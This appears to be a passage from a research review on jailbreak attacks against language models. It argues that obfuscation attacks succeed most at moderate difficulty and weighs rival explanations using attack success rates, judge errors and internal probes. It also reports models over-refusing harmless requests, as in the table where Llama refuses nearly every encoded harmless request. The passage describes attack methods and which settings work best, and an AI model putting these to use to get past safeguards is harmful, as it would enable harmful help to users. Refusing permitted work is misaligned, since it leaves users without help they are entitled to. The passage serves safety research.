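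Percentage points can understate a change that starts close to zero, so the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are also worth comparing. On Qwen3-VL, low resolution multiplied the odds by about 4.1 without the frame and about 3.8 with it. The degraded image may therefore have had much the same effect in both cases, while the frame brought more requests close to the point where refusal fails. On Doubao, however, low resolution multiplied the odds by about 2.8 without the frame and about 16 with it, so each disturbance may have made the other more effective. Two models are too few to say which pattern is typical.

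A text-only experiment also suggests that it matters how close a model already is to complying. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes random character changes to a prompt in order to break fragile attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which audits defences of this kind, SmoothLLM instead raised the number of successful attacks on the model Phi-4 from 24 to 38 out of 100. The proposed explanation is that the noise preserves the meaning of the request but disturbs the surface wording on which refusal depends, and that this is enough to make a model comply if it was already close to doing so. If so, more noise should widen the gap in such models. The difference of 14 in 100 is only a little more than two standard errors, so the result needs repeating before it can support much.

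### An encoding of adjustable difficulty

The other clear curve comes from an older paper, *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models an artificial encoding within the prompt and then made harmful requests in it. They could adjust the encoding's difficulty in small steps. For the detailed curves, they used two inexpensive models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 35 requests and six attempts at each. An automated judge screened the answers, and human reviewers removed the false positives.

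Success was highest at medium difficulty on both models. Huang and colleagues also classified the failures. With easy encodings, most failures were stock refusals, so success was low because the models' safety training was working. As the encoding became harder, refusals fell towards zero, and incoherent and unhelpful answers became more common. Success was low with the hardest encodings because the models could not use them at all.

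To measure how much the encoding impaired the models in general, the researchers gave them an encoded version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Scores fell steadily as difficulty rose, so the models had already lost some ability at the difficulty where jailbreaks succeeded most often. This seems to count against the idea that comprehension is still intact at that point. But a lower score doesn't show that a model misunderstood the question, because it also had to translate the question, recall the answer and reply correctly.

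Within each model family, attack success peaked higher for the more capable model. For Gemini models, attack success only fell as the encoding became harder. These models may have refused too few of the easy versions for extra difficulty to help the attacks. The high starting success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash in the image experiment suggests this, but the two experiments used different models and inputs, so the explanation is a guess.

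With 35 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the data can't locate the peak precisely. The overall rise and fall is still convincing because it coincides with the shift from refusals to incoherence.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A third study, *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025), measured refusal, understanding and success together. It found that mildly altered images often worked better than clean or heavily altered ones against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao 1.6. The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on images of text at five levels of irregularity. Their intent score estimates how much of the original request's meaning survived. The last column below is 100% minus refusals and successes.

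| Irregularity | Refused | Intent score | Successful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 58.5% | 0.250 | 42.5% | about 0% |
| Second | 50.9% | 0.255 | 50.2% | about 0% |
| Third | 36.1% | 0.253 | 56.8% | 7% |
| Fourth | 17.5% | 0.231 | 12.7% | 70% |
| Highest | 6.1% | 0.227 | 10.8% | 83% |

Over the first three difficulty levels, refusals fell by more than a third, the intent score hardly changed and jailbreak success rose, as the distraction explanation predicts. At the fourth level, success collapsed although refusals kept falling, and most answers were neither refusals nor useful help.

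Zhou and colleagues describe the trade-off with a slightly longer version of the earlier formula:

$$A = I\,(1-r)\,q$$

Here $A$ is the success rate, $I$ is the probability that enough of the harmful intent survives, $r$ is the probability of refusal when it does, and $q$ is the probability that an answer which isn't a refusal gives the help requested. Writing a prime for the rate of change as the disturbance grows, the relative change in success is

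$$\frac{A'}{A} = -\frac{r'}{1-r} + \frac{I'}{I} + \frac{q'}{q}$$

The first term is positive while refusals fall, and the other two are negative while understanding and answer quality decline. Success peaks where the gain from fewer refusals equals the combined loss from the other two terms.

The table allows a rough calculation of what caused the collapse. Between the third and fourth levels, the share of answers that were not refusals grew by a factor of 1.29, while the intent score fell to 0.91 of its former value. Together these changes would have raised success slightly, but success fell to 0.22 of its former value, so $q$ would have had to drop to about a fifth of what it was. Either the model still understood the gist of most requests but could not produce a usable answer, or the intent score does not capture the loss of details that an answer needs.

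Both possibilities complicate the claim that heavy load protects against jailbreaks only because the model no longer understands the request. A model that retains only the topic of a request has little to act on, so jailbreak success could start to fall while the model still does well on a test of general understanding.

Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images. A version with extra safety training gave no harmful help on clean images, but jailbreaks began to succeed under mild disturbance, and their success rate peaked before the disturbance reached its strongest setting. The standard versions already complied often, and the same disturbance mostly made them comply less. The dominant-response rule from the persuasion experiments predicts this reversal, because a disturbance should weaken whichever response would otherwise prevail.

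GPT-5 showed a smaller version of the curve in a related test. Its refusal rate fell from 97.7% on undisturbed images to 85.2% at the strongest setting. A judge model's average severity score for GPT-5's answers rose from 1.45 to 2.24 with mild disturbance, then fell to 1.73.

### Where the curve is flat or missing

Obfuscation has worked much less well on some newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with six fixed ways of disguising a request, most of them forms of obfuscation. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco did not run this test on Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study.

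Attacks that kept the request readable did much better. When another model repeatedly rewrote requests in response to the target's answers, the best method succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. A single persuasive rewording succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1. These methods change a request's apparent purpose without making it much harder to read, so processing load does not obviously explain their success.

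Huang and colleagues found that the best difficulty differs between models, so a fixed disguise that suits one model may be too easy or too hard for another. Franco's results could therefore miss a narrow peak between the tested settings. But with six disguises and nearly 47,000 attempts per model, they make a broad peak unlikely.

A low success rate can also hide a different problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. The models received each request in plain text, and then with look-alike characters in place of ordinary letters, inside a wrapper that told the model to expect encoded text.

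| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

*Share of requests refused.*

Llama refused almost every request, harmful or harmless, so it had stopped distinguishing between the two sets. A benchmark with only harmful requests would not reveal this and would rate all four models as safe against this encoding. Much of Llama's refusal of harmless requests came from the wrapper. When Zhang and colleagues put ordinary, readable text inside it, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 10% without the wrapper. Qwen2.5 refused 12% with the wrapper, almost the same as without it.

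The models could decode between 88% and 98% of the text, so an inability to read it wasn't the problem either. Low success on an obfuscated request can therefore have at least three causes: the model recognises the harm, it can't follow the request, or it refuses anything in that format. The explanation from persuasion research covers only the first two.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that difficulty alone controls refusal. Three of the models perfectly decoded a second encoding, which used decorative letters. With this encoding, Llama refused only 59% of harmful requests and Tülu 44%, far less than with look-alike characters, which they read slightly less accurately. If reading errors are a fair guide to load, the encoding with the lighter load reduced refusals more. An encoding might impose a heavy load without causing errors, but researchers would then need another way to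 measure the load.

Franco's test had no harmless requests, so its very low success rates don't measure how selectively the models refused. A model that often returns nothing will score well on any such test. In the two attack families used on all three models, Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8.

Obfuscation can still appear effective against small open models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared five families of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscation had the highest average success rate, 62.3%, against 7.7% for direct requests. But this figure includes answers that the judge model rated as only partly harmful, and it rated just 7.1% as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman call the result provisional, because nobody has validated the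 judge against human ratings and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. The safest reading is that obfuscation often stopped these models from refusing outright but seldom got fully harmful answers from them.

Manjusha and Emani (*Poisoned Skills*, 2026) found that obfuscation can also make an existing jailbreak less effective. They planted a jailbreak in a file of instructions that an AI agent loads when it starts, and asked seven open models 270 forbidden questions. The average success rate was 44.8% with the questions in plain text. Altering the questions in a way that a human reader could not see left the rate almost unchanged at 43.4%, while a visible and much stranger alteration lowered it to 30.1%.

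The models behind this average differed widely. With the visible alteration, success on Llama 4 Maverick fell from 31.9% to 0.4%, while success on a Gemma model barely changed, from 68.9% to 69.3%. Llama may have failed to decode the questions, or it may have recognised them as harmful despite the alteration. Manjusha and Emani did not measure decoding, so their figures don't show which. They also reformatted the planted jailbreak in that condition, so the change in the questions may not account for the whole drop.

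These results don't contradict the image experiment, where load helped a jailbreak that was already in place. If jailbreak success follows an inverted U, it can rise or fall between two difficulty levels, depending on which side of the peak they are on. Because the inverted U fits either outcome, these results give it no real support. Only testing several difficulty levels, with a separate measure of comprehension, could have produced evidence against it.

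### The falling side moves as models improve

If a hard encoding protects a model only because the model can't follow it, better models should lose this protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. The study applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used some form of encoding, to harmless biology questions and measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost. Because the questions were harmless, refusals interfered much less, so the results mostly reflect how well the models could still answer.

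Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length before answering. Much of the difference came from the models' ability to decode. In a review of transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy ($r = 0.79$), and Opus 4.5 could decode four encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not.

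In the invented example from the first section, refusal fell to 0.1 and comprehension to 0.05 at a heavy load, so 4.5% of attacks succeeded. If comprehension were 0.9 at that load, 81% would succeed with refusal still at 0.1, but only 0.9% with refusal at 0.99. Better comprehension moves the drop in success towards harder inputs, but whether attacks succeed on those inputs depends on how much refusal weakens at the same loads.

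Zhu and colleagues measured only the first of these, and they studied lost accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards. Franco's results on Opus 4.8 suggest that a model that reads obfuscated text well can also keep refusing harmful requests written in it. The two studies give reason not to rely on a model's confusion as a safeguard, but they don't imply that more capable models are easier to jailbreak with encodings.

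Even with the best model, jailbreak success still declines somewhat on harder tasks. Across all the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% of its normal level on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require much reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that depends mainly on recall. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks. A heavily obfuscated request for a fact may therefore succeed where an equally obfuscated request for a complicated plan produces something useless.

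Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting with each jailbreak and reported the best score, which is what a determined attacker would look for. Losses with a typical prompt would be larger. They also tested only Claude models. Still, Huang and colleagues had seen a similar shift in 2024, finding that stronger models could use encodings that were too hard for weaker ones.

### How judges and repeated attempts change the curve

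The choice of judge matters most at the highest difficulty, where models produce strange answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models with requests translated into languages that have little training data. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time under the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% under the stricter judge based on StrongREJECT. They read 50 of the selected answers from one model and found that in 31 the model had taken translation to be the task and merely translated the request back into English.

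A judge's errors can even create a curve by themselves. Suppose that the true success rate is $p$, that the judge correctly accepts a fraction $t$ of real successes, and that it wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of failures. The measured rate is

$$p_{obs} = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

With $p = 0.02$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, the measured rate is about 3%. If the answers become garbled and $f$ rises to 0.3, the measured rate is about 31%, even though the attack works no better. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a judge's error rates can differ between kinds of jailbreak and that attacks which confuse a model may produce more false successes. Using the same judge at every difficulty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a fair curve.

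Some of these errors are mundane. Niloy and Rahaman's phrase-matching judge gave a jailbreak success rate of 40.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% on the older Llama 3 8B. With a model as judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. The phrase list used straight apostrophes, but many of the newer model's refusals used curly ones, so the phrase-matching judge counted "I can’t" as a success. A judge that Zhang and colleagues used reported a jailbreak in 61% to 70% of the replies to plain, harmless requests.

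Even with more careful judging, researchers must choose what counts as a successful jailbreak. Song and colleagues used three judge models, which agreed on 95.9% of the answers, and left the rest to human experts. Under their instructions, an answer was unsafe if it merely agreed to help with an obviously harmful request. Huang and colleagues' reviewers required an answer to give practical, accurate and specific help. The heights of the two experiments' peaks are therefore not comparable, though each curve is informative on its own.

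Franco kept the verdicts of five judge models and could vary how many had to agree for an attack to count as a success. Across the two attack families used on all three target models, the success rate on Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one judge was enough, 5.8% if four had to agree and 1.4% if all five did. Opus 4.8 looked less robust than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule and more robust under the stricter ones.

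Repeated attempts distort the curve differently. The earlier calculation, where a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, applies separately at each difficulty. The following example uses invented single-attempt chances and assumes attempts are independent.

| Attempts per request | Very easy | Easy | Middling | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 1% |
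| 20 | 18% | 88% | over 99% | 88% | 18% |
| 90 | 60% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 60% |

The success rate has a clear peak with one attempt (top row), but with 90 attempts (bottom row) it forms a broad plateau, and even the easiest and hardest tasks look dangerous. The bottom row matters for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a researcher who wants to know where refusal is weakest needs the top row. Huang and colleagues used six attempts for their difficulty curves and between 6 and 47 for their main results, including a success rate of 86.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 20 attempts. On every model, repeated attempts more than doubled the single-attempt rate.

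Repeated attempts could also help to identify why success falls at high difficulty. A model that can't extract anything from an image will fail every time, even over 90 attempts. If success at high difficulty climbs with more attempts, the model must sometimes be able to follow the request.

To measure the effect of obfuscation, researchers need to give the plain request as many attempts as the obfuscated one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded under the stricter judge. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests succeeded at least once. If the researchers had allowed 100 attempts for an obfuscated version and only one for the original, they could have attributed to obfuscation an increase that came entirely from repeated attempts.

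## Rival explanations and why the curve alone cannot decide

The measured curves show that a model's refusals can weaken while the model still reads a request well, but they don't show why. Distraction is one possible cause, and jailbreak research offers at least two others, either of which could produce the same curve.

### McGuire's two-factor model

Persuasion researchers had a similar problem long before language models. In 1968 McGuire proposed that persuasion is the product of two probabilities:

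$$P(\text{persuasion}) = P(\text{comprehension}) \times P(\text{yielding})$$

McGuire wanted to explain how personality affects persuasion, and he saw that one trait could push the probabilities of comprehension and yielding in opposite directions. A confident listener may understand more of a speech than an anxious one but yield to less of it. With invented numbers, low self-esteem might mean a comprehension of 0.3 and a yielding of 0.8, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Moderate self-esteem might give 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and high self-esteem 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person with moderate self-esteem would be the easiest to persuade.

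Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested this in a 1992 meta-analysis. People with moderate self-esteem were indeed easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem. Like McGuire, Rhodes and Wood explained this by saying that people with low self-esteem had trouble taking in the message and people with high self-esteem tended not to yield to it. They found no such peak for intelligence; more intelligent people were harder to influence.

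The result for intelligence looks like a failure of the model, but the formula allows it too. Suppose that a trait $x$ runs from 0 to 1, that yielding is $1-x$, and that comprehension is $x^k$, where a small $k$ stands for an easy message. Then

$$P(\text{persuasion}) = x^k(1-x), \qquad \text{with its peak at } x = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

For an easy message with $k = 0.1$, the peak is at about 0.09 and nearly everyone is past it, so persuasion seems only to fall as the trait increases. For a hard message with $k = 3$, the peak is at 0.75 and most people are on the rising side. Unless researchers measure comprehension separately, they can fit the model to a rise, a fall or a peak.

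The formula can also fit effects with many different causes. For example, a speaker's credibility can change opinions without changing how many arguments people remember, and the model treats the whole effect as a change in yielding. Chaiken noted that by 1980 much persuasion research assumed that features of the speaker, message and audience matter only through comprehension or yielding. Rhodes and Wood also compared kinds of people, not levels of distraction. Their review is decent evidence that two opposed processes can produce a peak, but it doesn't test whether distraction drives either process.

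### One curve, several causes

The earlier formula for jailbreak success has the same structure as McGuire's. With $U$ for the chance of understanding and $R$ for the chance of refusing an understood request, it becomes

$$S = U(1-R)$$

With invented numbers, success might be 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05 for an easy request, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for a medium one and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a hard one. The formula does not depend on why $R$ falls, so any cause that lowers it well before $U$ collapses will produce an inverted U.

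Even the middling value of $R$ has more than one possible origin. Leaving aside models that refuse anything in a strange format, a refusal takes two steps. The model's processing has to register that the request is harmful, which happens with some probability $D$, and this has to lead to a refusal, with probability $A$:

$$R = D \times A$$

A model that registers the harm half of the time and always acts on it has $R = 0.5 \times 1$. A model that always registers the harm and acts on it half of the time has $R = 1 \times 0.5$. Success is 45% for both, although the first model sometimes fails to recognize the harm and the second sometimes fails to act on it.

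### Reduced scrutiny: decoding and checking compete

On this account, decoding a difficult request leaves less processing for the check that would lead to a refusal. Huang and colleagues call their version "computational overload". A model given a request in an unfamiliar encoding must translate it, work out an answer, translate the answer back and classify the content as safe or unsafe. They argue that as translation takes up more of a limited amount of computation, the model does worse at the other tasks, including safety classification. Song and colleagues make nearly the same argument about degraded images with their "Cognitive Overload" hypothesis.

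A standard model does about as much calculation for an easy token as for a hard one, so "limited computation" needs a more concrete meaning. It can mean the fixed number of layers that each token passes through. If the model uses the early layers to work out what the letters spell, only the later layers can check what the request means. This resembles Albarracin and Wyer's argument that distraction does the most harm to steps that cannot start until an earlier one finishes.

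But answering also has to wait for decoding, so the account still has to explain why the check is impaired more than the answer. The reason may be timing, because a refusal usually comes at the very start of a response, which leaves little time for the check, while the model can keep working on the answer for as long as it is writing.

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) did not study jailbreaks, but it gives some support to the idea of limited processing. It had models interpret sentences and do arithmetic at the same time. Several models came to rely less on grammar and more on plausibility, which might lead a reader to take "The postman bit the dog" to mean that the dog bit the postman. The comparison condition contained the same arithmetic expressions without the second task, so the longer, messier input doesn't explain the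 change. The pattern varied between models, and interpreting a sentence is a different task from deciding whether to refuse a request. Still, the result shows that a second task can push a model towards cruder processing that is often good enough.

Huang and colleagues' evidence for overload is that scores on a general knowledge test fell steadily as their encoding became harder. Overload predicts this decline, but a model should also do worse on a form of input it has rarely or never seen, even with computation to spare. The decline therefore doesn't show whether the cause is overload or unfamiliarity.

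### Mismatched generalization: refusal training covers less

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the explanation that most later work starts from. Safety examples are far fewer and less varied than pretraining text, so the model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. If a request arrives in a form the model can read but its refusal training did not cover, the model answers it like any other request. On this view, the model never learned to apply the check to that kind of input, so the failure isn't due to a lack of resources for the check.

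A gap between what refusal training covered and what the model can read produces an inverted U in jailbreak success without any competition for processing. As a request departs further from plain text, it first falls outside what refusal training covered and later becomes unreadable to the model. Success is highest between these two points.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Writing both the request and the answer in a standard text encoding raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 3% to 34%. The rate for the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. A harder cipher made 62% of GPT-4's responses unclear too. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to the standard encoding because it could read it but had not learned to refuse requests written in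 it.

When only the request was encoded, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 9% of the time, or on about three of 32 requests. Encoding the request was therefore not enough to get past most refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model also reacts to what it has written so far, which would be harder if the answer were also encoded.

Claude v1.3 gives better evidence that refusal depends on the forms of request covered in training. Anthropic appeared to have trained it to refuse harmful role play, and nearly all the role-play jailbreaks that worked on at least half of the requests with GPT-4 failed completely on Claude. Claude also refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing. But at least one other method succeeded on each of the 32 harmful requests.

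Two recent attack papers describe a similar gap. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Babel*, hypothesize that a model's safety components stop recognizing a disguised request before the model as a whole does. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, hypothesizes that, past some threshold of difficulty, safety training stops working but the model's tendency to be helpful remains.

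Huang and colleagues say that their results depart from mismatched generalization. They have a point against a narrow version of it, in which the models' original training covered the encodings and safety training didn't, because they generated their encodings at random and taught them within the prompt. A broader version could still hold, since the ability to learn a new code from examples may extend to more kinds of input than refusal does.

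That flexibility is also the account's weakness, because almost any successful jailbreak can be explained as a form that refusal training missed, and outsiders don't know what the training data of commercial models contain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

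Combining jailbreak methods doesn't show which explanation is right either, because every account predicts that a combination will be stronger than a single method. Wei and colleagues' best combination reached a 94% success rate on GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist several techniques one at a time and fail when they are combined, because the combination lies outside what safety training covered. But a combination is also harder to process, and it usually contains more instructions that push the model towards answering.

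### What happens when a model has less computation

Obfuscation makes a request both harder to process and less familiar. A cleaner test would leave the request in plain text and reduce the computation available to the model. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Recurrent-depth models pass the text through the same block of layers several times, and whoever runs the model can choose the number of passes, or loops. Using fewer loops reduces the computation without changing the weights.

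The results for one model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, were as follows. The safety figures include only responses that passed a check for broken or repetitive text.

| Loops | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given real help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (full) | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% |
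| 1 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% |

With two loops instead of four, the model kept 89% of its accuracy in mathematics but gave harmful help more than five times as often. Azizi and colleagues could still detect the harm inside the model using a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.967 after a single loop and 0.986 at full depth. So $D$ seems to have stayed high while $A$ fell, although a probe can find information that the model does not use.

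This gives some support to the reduced-scrutiny explanation, since taking away computation removed refusal before it removed much else. The pattern didn't carry over to ordinary models, though. When Azizi and colleagues deleted two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, it kept only 63% of its accuracy in mathematics but 89% of its refusal gap, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Deleting layers is crude and may damage a model in ways that a hard input doesn't. Even so, refusal is evidently not always the first ability to degrade when a model has less computation.

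Developers normally train these models to refuse only at full depth, so refusal training doesn't cover a model running with fewer loops. Azizi and colleagues then trained copies of a sister model, Ouro-1.4B, on the same refusal examples, either at full depth or at randomly chosen depths. When run with one loop, the copy trained at full depth refused nearly everything, including 86.5% of harmless requests, and its refusal gap was 12 percentage points. The copy trained at random depths had a gap of 40 points.

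Both copies had the same amount of computation at one loop, so much of the difference between them must come from what their training covered. But the better copy still refused 58.5% of harmless requests at one loop, and its gap at full depth was 80 points, so a shortage of computation also mattered. The experiment supports both reduced scrutiny and mismatched generalization. It also suggests that they may be parts of one failure, in which a model that has practised refusal under only one condition needs more processing to refuse than it otherwise would.

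### Competing objectives: the pull to comply outweighs refusal

The other failure that Wei and colleagues describe can occur even when the harmful request is undisguised. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The model may then recognise a request as harmful and still comply, because its tendency to follow instructions is stronger than its tendency to refuse.

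Wei and colleagues tested this by adding harmless-looking instructions that made a refusal awkward to write. Two jailbreaks of this kind succeeded on 22% and 25% of 32 requests with GPT-4. When the researchers changed the instructions so that they no longer worked against a refusal, success dropped to 6% and 0%. Each version added a similar amount of text, so extra length can't explain the difference. The counts are small, with seven and eight successes dropping to two and none, but success fell in both comparisons. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces another jailbreak to a related conflict between a model's tendency to continue the text it is given and its later training to refuse.

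The best case for this account comes from role play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and compared a model's internal activity for the two. The average difference between them gives a direction, $r$, for the plain requests. Inside a role-play wrapper the same calculation gives $\delta$, and the researchers measured how much of the original difference remained:

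$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score near 1 means that the wrapper left the difference intact along that direction, and a score near 0 means that the difference nearly vanished. In three model families, the difference stayed strong over the words of the request, even when the wrapper had turned a refusal into a response, but it weakened just before the answer began. Refusals returned when Chowdhury and colleagues reversed selected internal changes at that point, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation.

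The request stayed in plain language, so difficulty reading it is an unlikely explanation. The experiment doesn't quite prove that a rival objective outweighed refusal, because an unfamiliar wrapper might also break the link between recognising harm and refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the effect of one part of a wrapper depended on which other parts were present, so the parts' effects on compliance are probably not simply additive.

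A simple model of the conflict shows how this account could produce the numbers in the worked example. Let $a$ be the strength of the tendency to refuse and $h$ the strength of the pull to comply, and let the chance of refusal be

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-h)}}$$

With $a = 4$ and $h = 1$, the model refuses about 95% of the time. If an added instruction raises $h$ to 4, the refusal rate falls to 50%, although nothing has weakened the model's recognition of harm. The rate also falls to 50% if blurring the text lowers $a$ to 1 while $h$ stays at 1. An observer who sees only refusals and successes can't tell whether $a$ or $h$ has changed.

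The competing objectives account explains the image experiment less well. Song and colleagues used the same role-play frame at every resolution, so the instructions to comply stayed the same, yet the success rate rose and fell. The account explains why the frame helped but not, by itself, why resolution mattered. It is much better at explaining why readable, persuasive rewordings worked on recent Claude models.

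Different jailbreaks may have different causes. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence, tracked a model's internal signals of harmfulness and refusal while it read prompts that used three jailbreak methods. Role play suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. Repeated rewriting suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal was active, and a method that changed the request's form more radically suppressed both. With role play and rewriting, both signals recovered strongly once the model had started to answer, but by then it was too late to change course. This fits the suggestion that a check has to finish early. The differences between methods also mean that evidence about role play may not transfer to obfuscation.

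### Where the predictions differ

The accounts differ more in what they predict about changes to the input, the training or the order of processing.

| Change | Reduced scrutiny | Mismatched generalization | Competing objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant load beside a plain request | Refusal weakens, and weakens more as the load gets heavier | Little effect if the format is familiar | Little effect unless the extra task adds pressure to comply |
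| Refusal training on the unfamiliar form | Helps only as far as it makes decoding or checking easier | Helps a great deal with that form, and less with others | Helps only as far as it makes refusal outweigh the pull to comply |
| A check made after decoding | Helps, because decoding no longer competes with it | Helps, because the check works on plain text | Helps little unless the check can block the answer |

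Irrelevant load offers the clearest contrast, because the request stays in a form that refusal training certainly covered. But Wei and colleagues count long runs of unrelated requests as mismatched generalization, because safety training is unlikely to have included such prompts. One of their jailbreaks of this type succeeded on 44% of requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3, and a supporter of reduced scrutiny could attribute the same result to distraction. A better experiment would keep the format constant and vary only the difficulty of the added work, for example by placing either an easy or a hard sum beside the same request. Reduced scrutiny predicts fewer refusals with the hard sum, while mismatched generalization predicts no difference, because the two prompts look almost equally familiar.

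Training a model on the unfamiliar form is a less decisive test than it appears. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which changing the surface of a request changes the response even though the intent stays the same. The method uses 100 harmful requests to train a model to refuse the jailbroken version as it would the plain one, then tests it on 100 others in the same format. Success on such a test would fit mismatched generalization well, but reduced scrutiny could also explain it, because practice can make a task less demanding. The apparent effect of role-play training on Claude v1.3 suggests that refusal training can also strengthen refusal against a competing instruction.

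Training a model to decode the unfamiliar form using only harmless text would better distinguish the explanations. If decoding had been taking processing away from the safety check, easier decoding should restore some refusals, even without new examples of refusing. If the model had merely never learned to refuse in that form, the training should leave refusals as rare as before, and it might raise the jailbreak's success rate by improving the answers.

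Song and colleagues propose a check after decoding, in which the model transcribes the image, assesses whether the content is safe, and only then responds. If reduced scrutiny is the right explanation, the check should help because the model no longer has to read and check at once. It should also help under mismatched generalization, because the transcript is ordinary text, which refusal training did cover. A developer could therefore adopt the check without knowing which explanation is right, but its success would not settle that question.

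## What happens inside the model at the peak

At the resolutions where jailbreaks succeed most often, a model can read most of the text in an image but still gives harmful help. It may never detect the harm, detect it too late to change its answer, or detect it in time and comply anyway. The answers look the same in all three cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to determine which occurred.

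### How a probe works

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To find out whether a hidden state contains information about harm, a researcher trains a probe in four steps:

1. Collect texts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless".
2. Run the model on each text and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token, usually the last.
3. Fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score below is close to 1 for harmful texts and close to 0 for harmless ones.
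4. Test the probe on texts that played no part in the fitting.

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For a toy hidden state of two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, with $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. A score above 0.5 counts as harmful. Probing doesn't change the model. The researcher can use a separate probe for each layer to find how deep in the model the distinction between harmful and harmless becomes readable.

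### Late detection of degraded images

Song and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, keeping a fifth for testing. They then applied the probes to images of text without retraining. Sharp images of harmful requests scored as harmful from the early layers on. Images at the resolutions where jailbreaks worked best scored as harmless in the early layers and as harmful only in deeper ones. Song and colleagues conclude that deciphering the letters takes up the early layers, so the request gets past the safety checks there.

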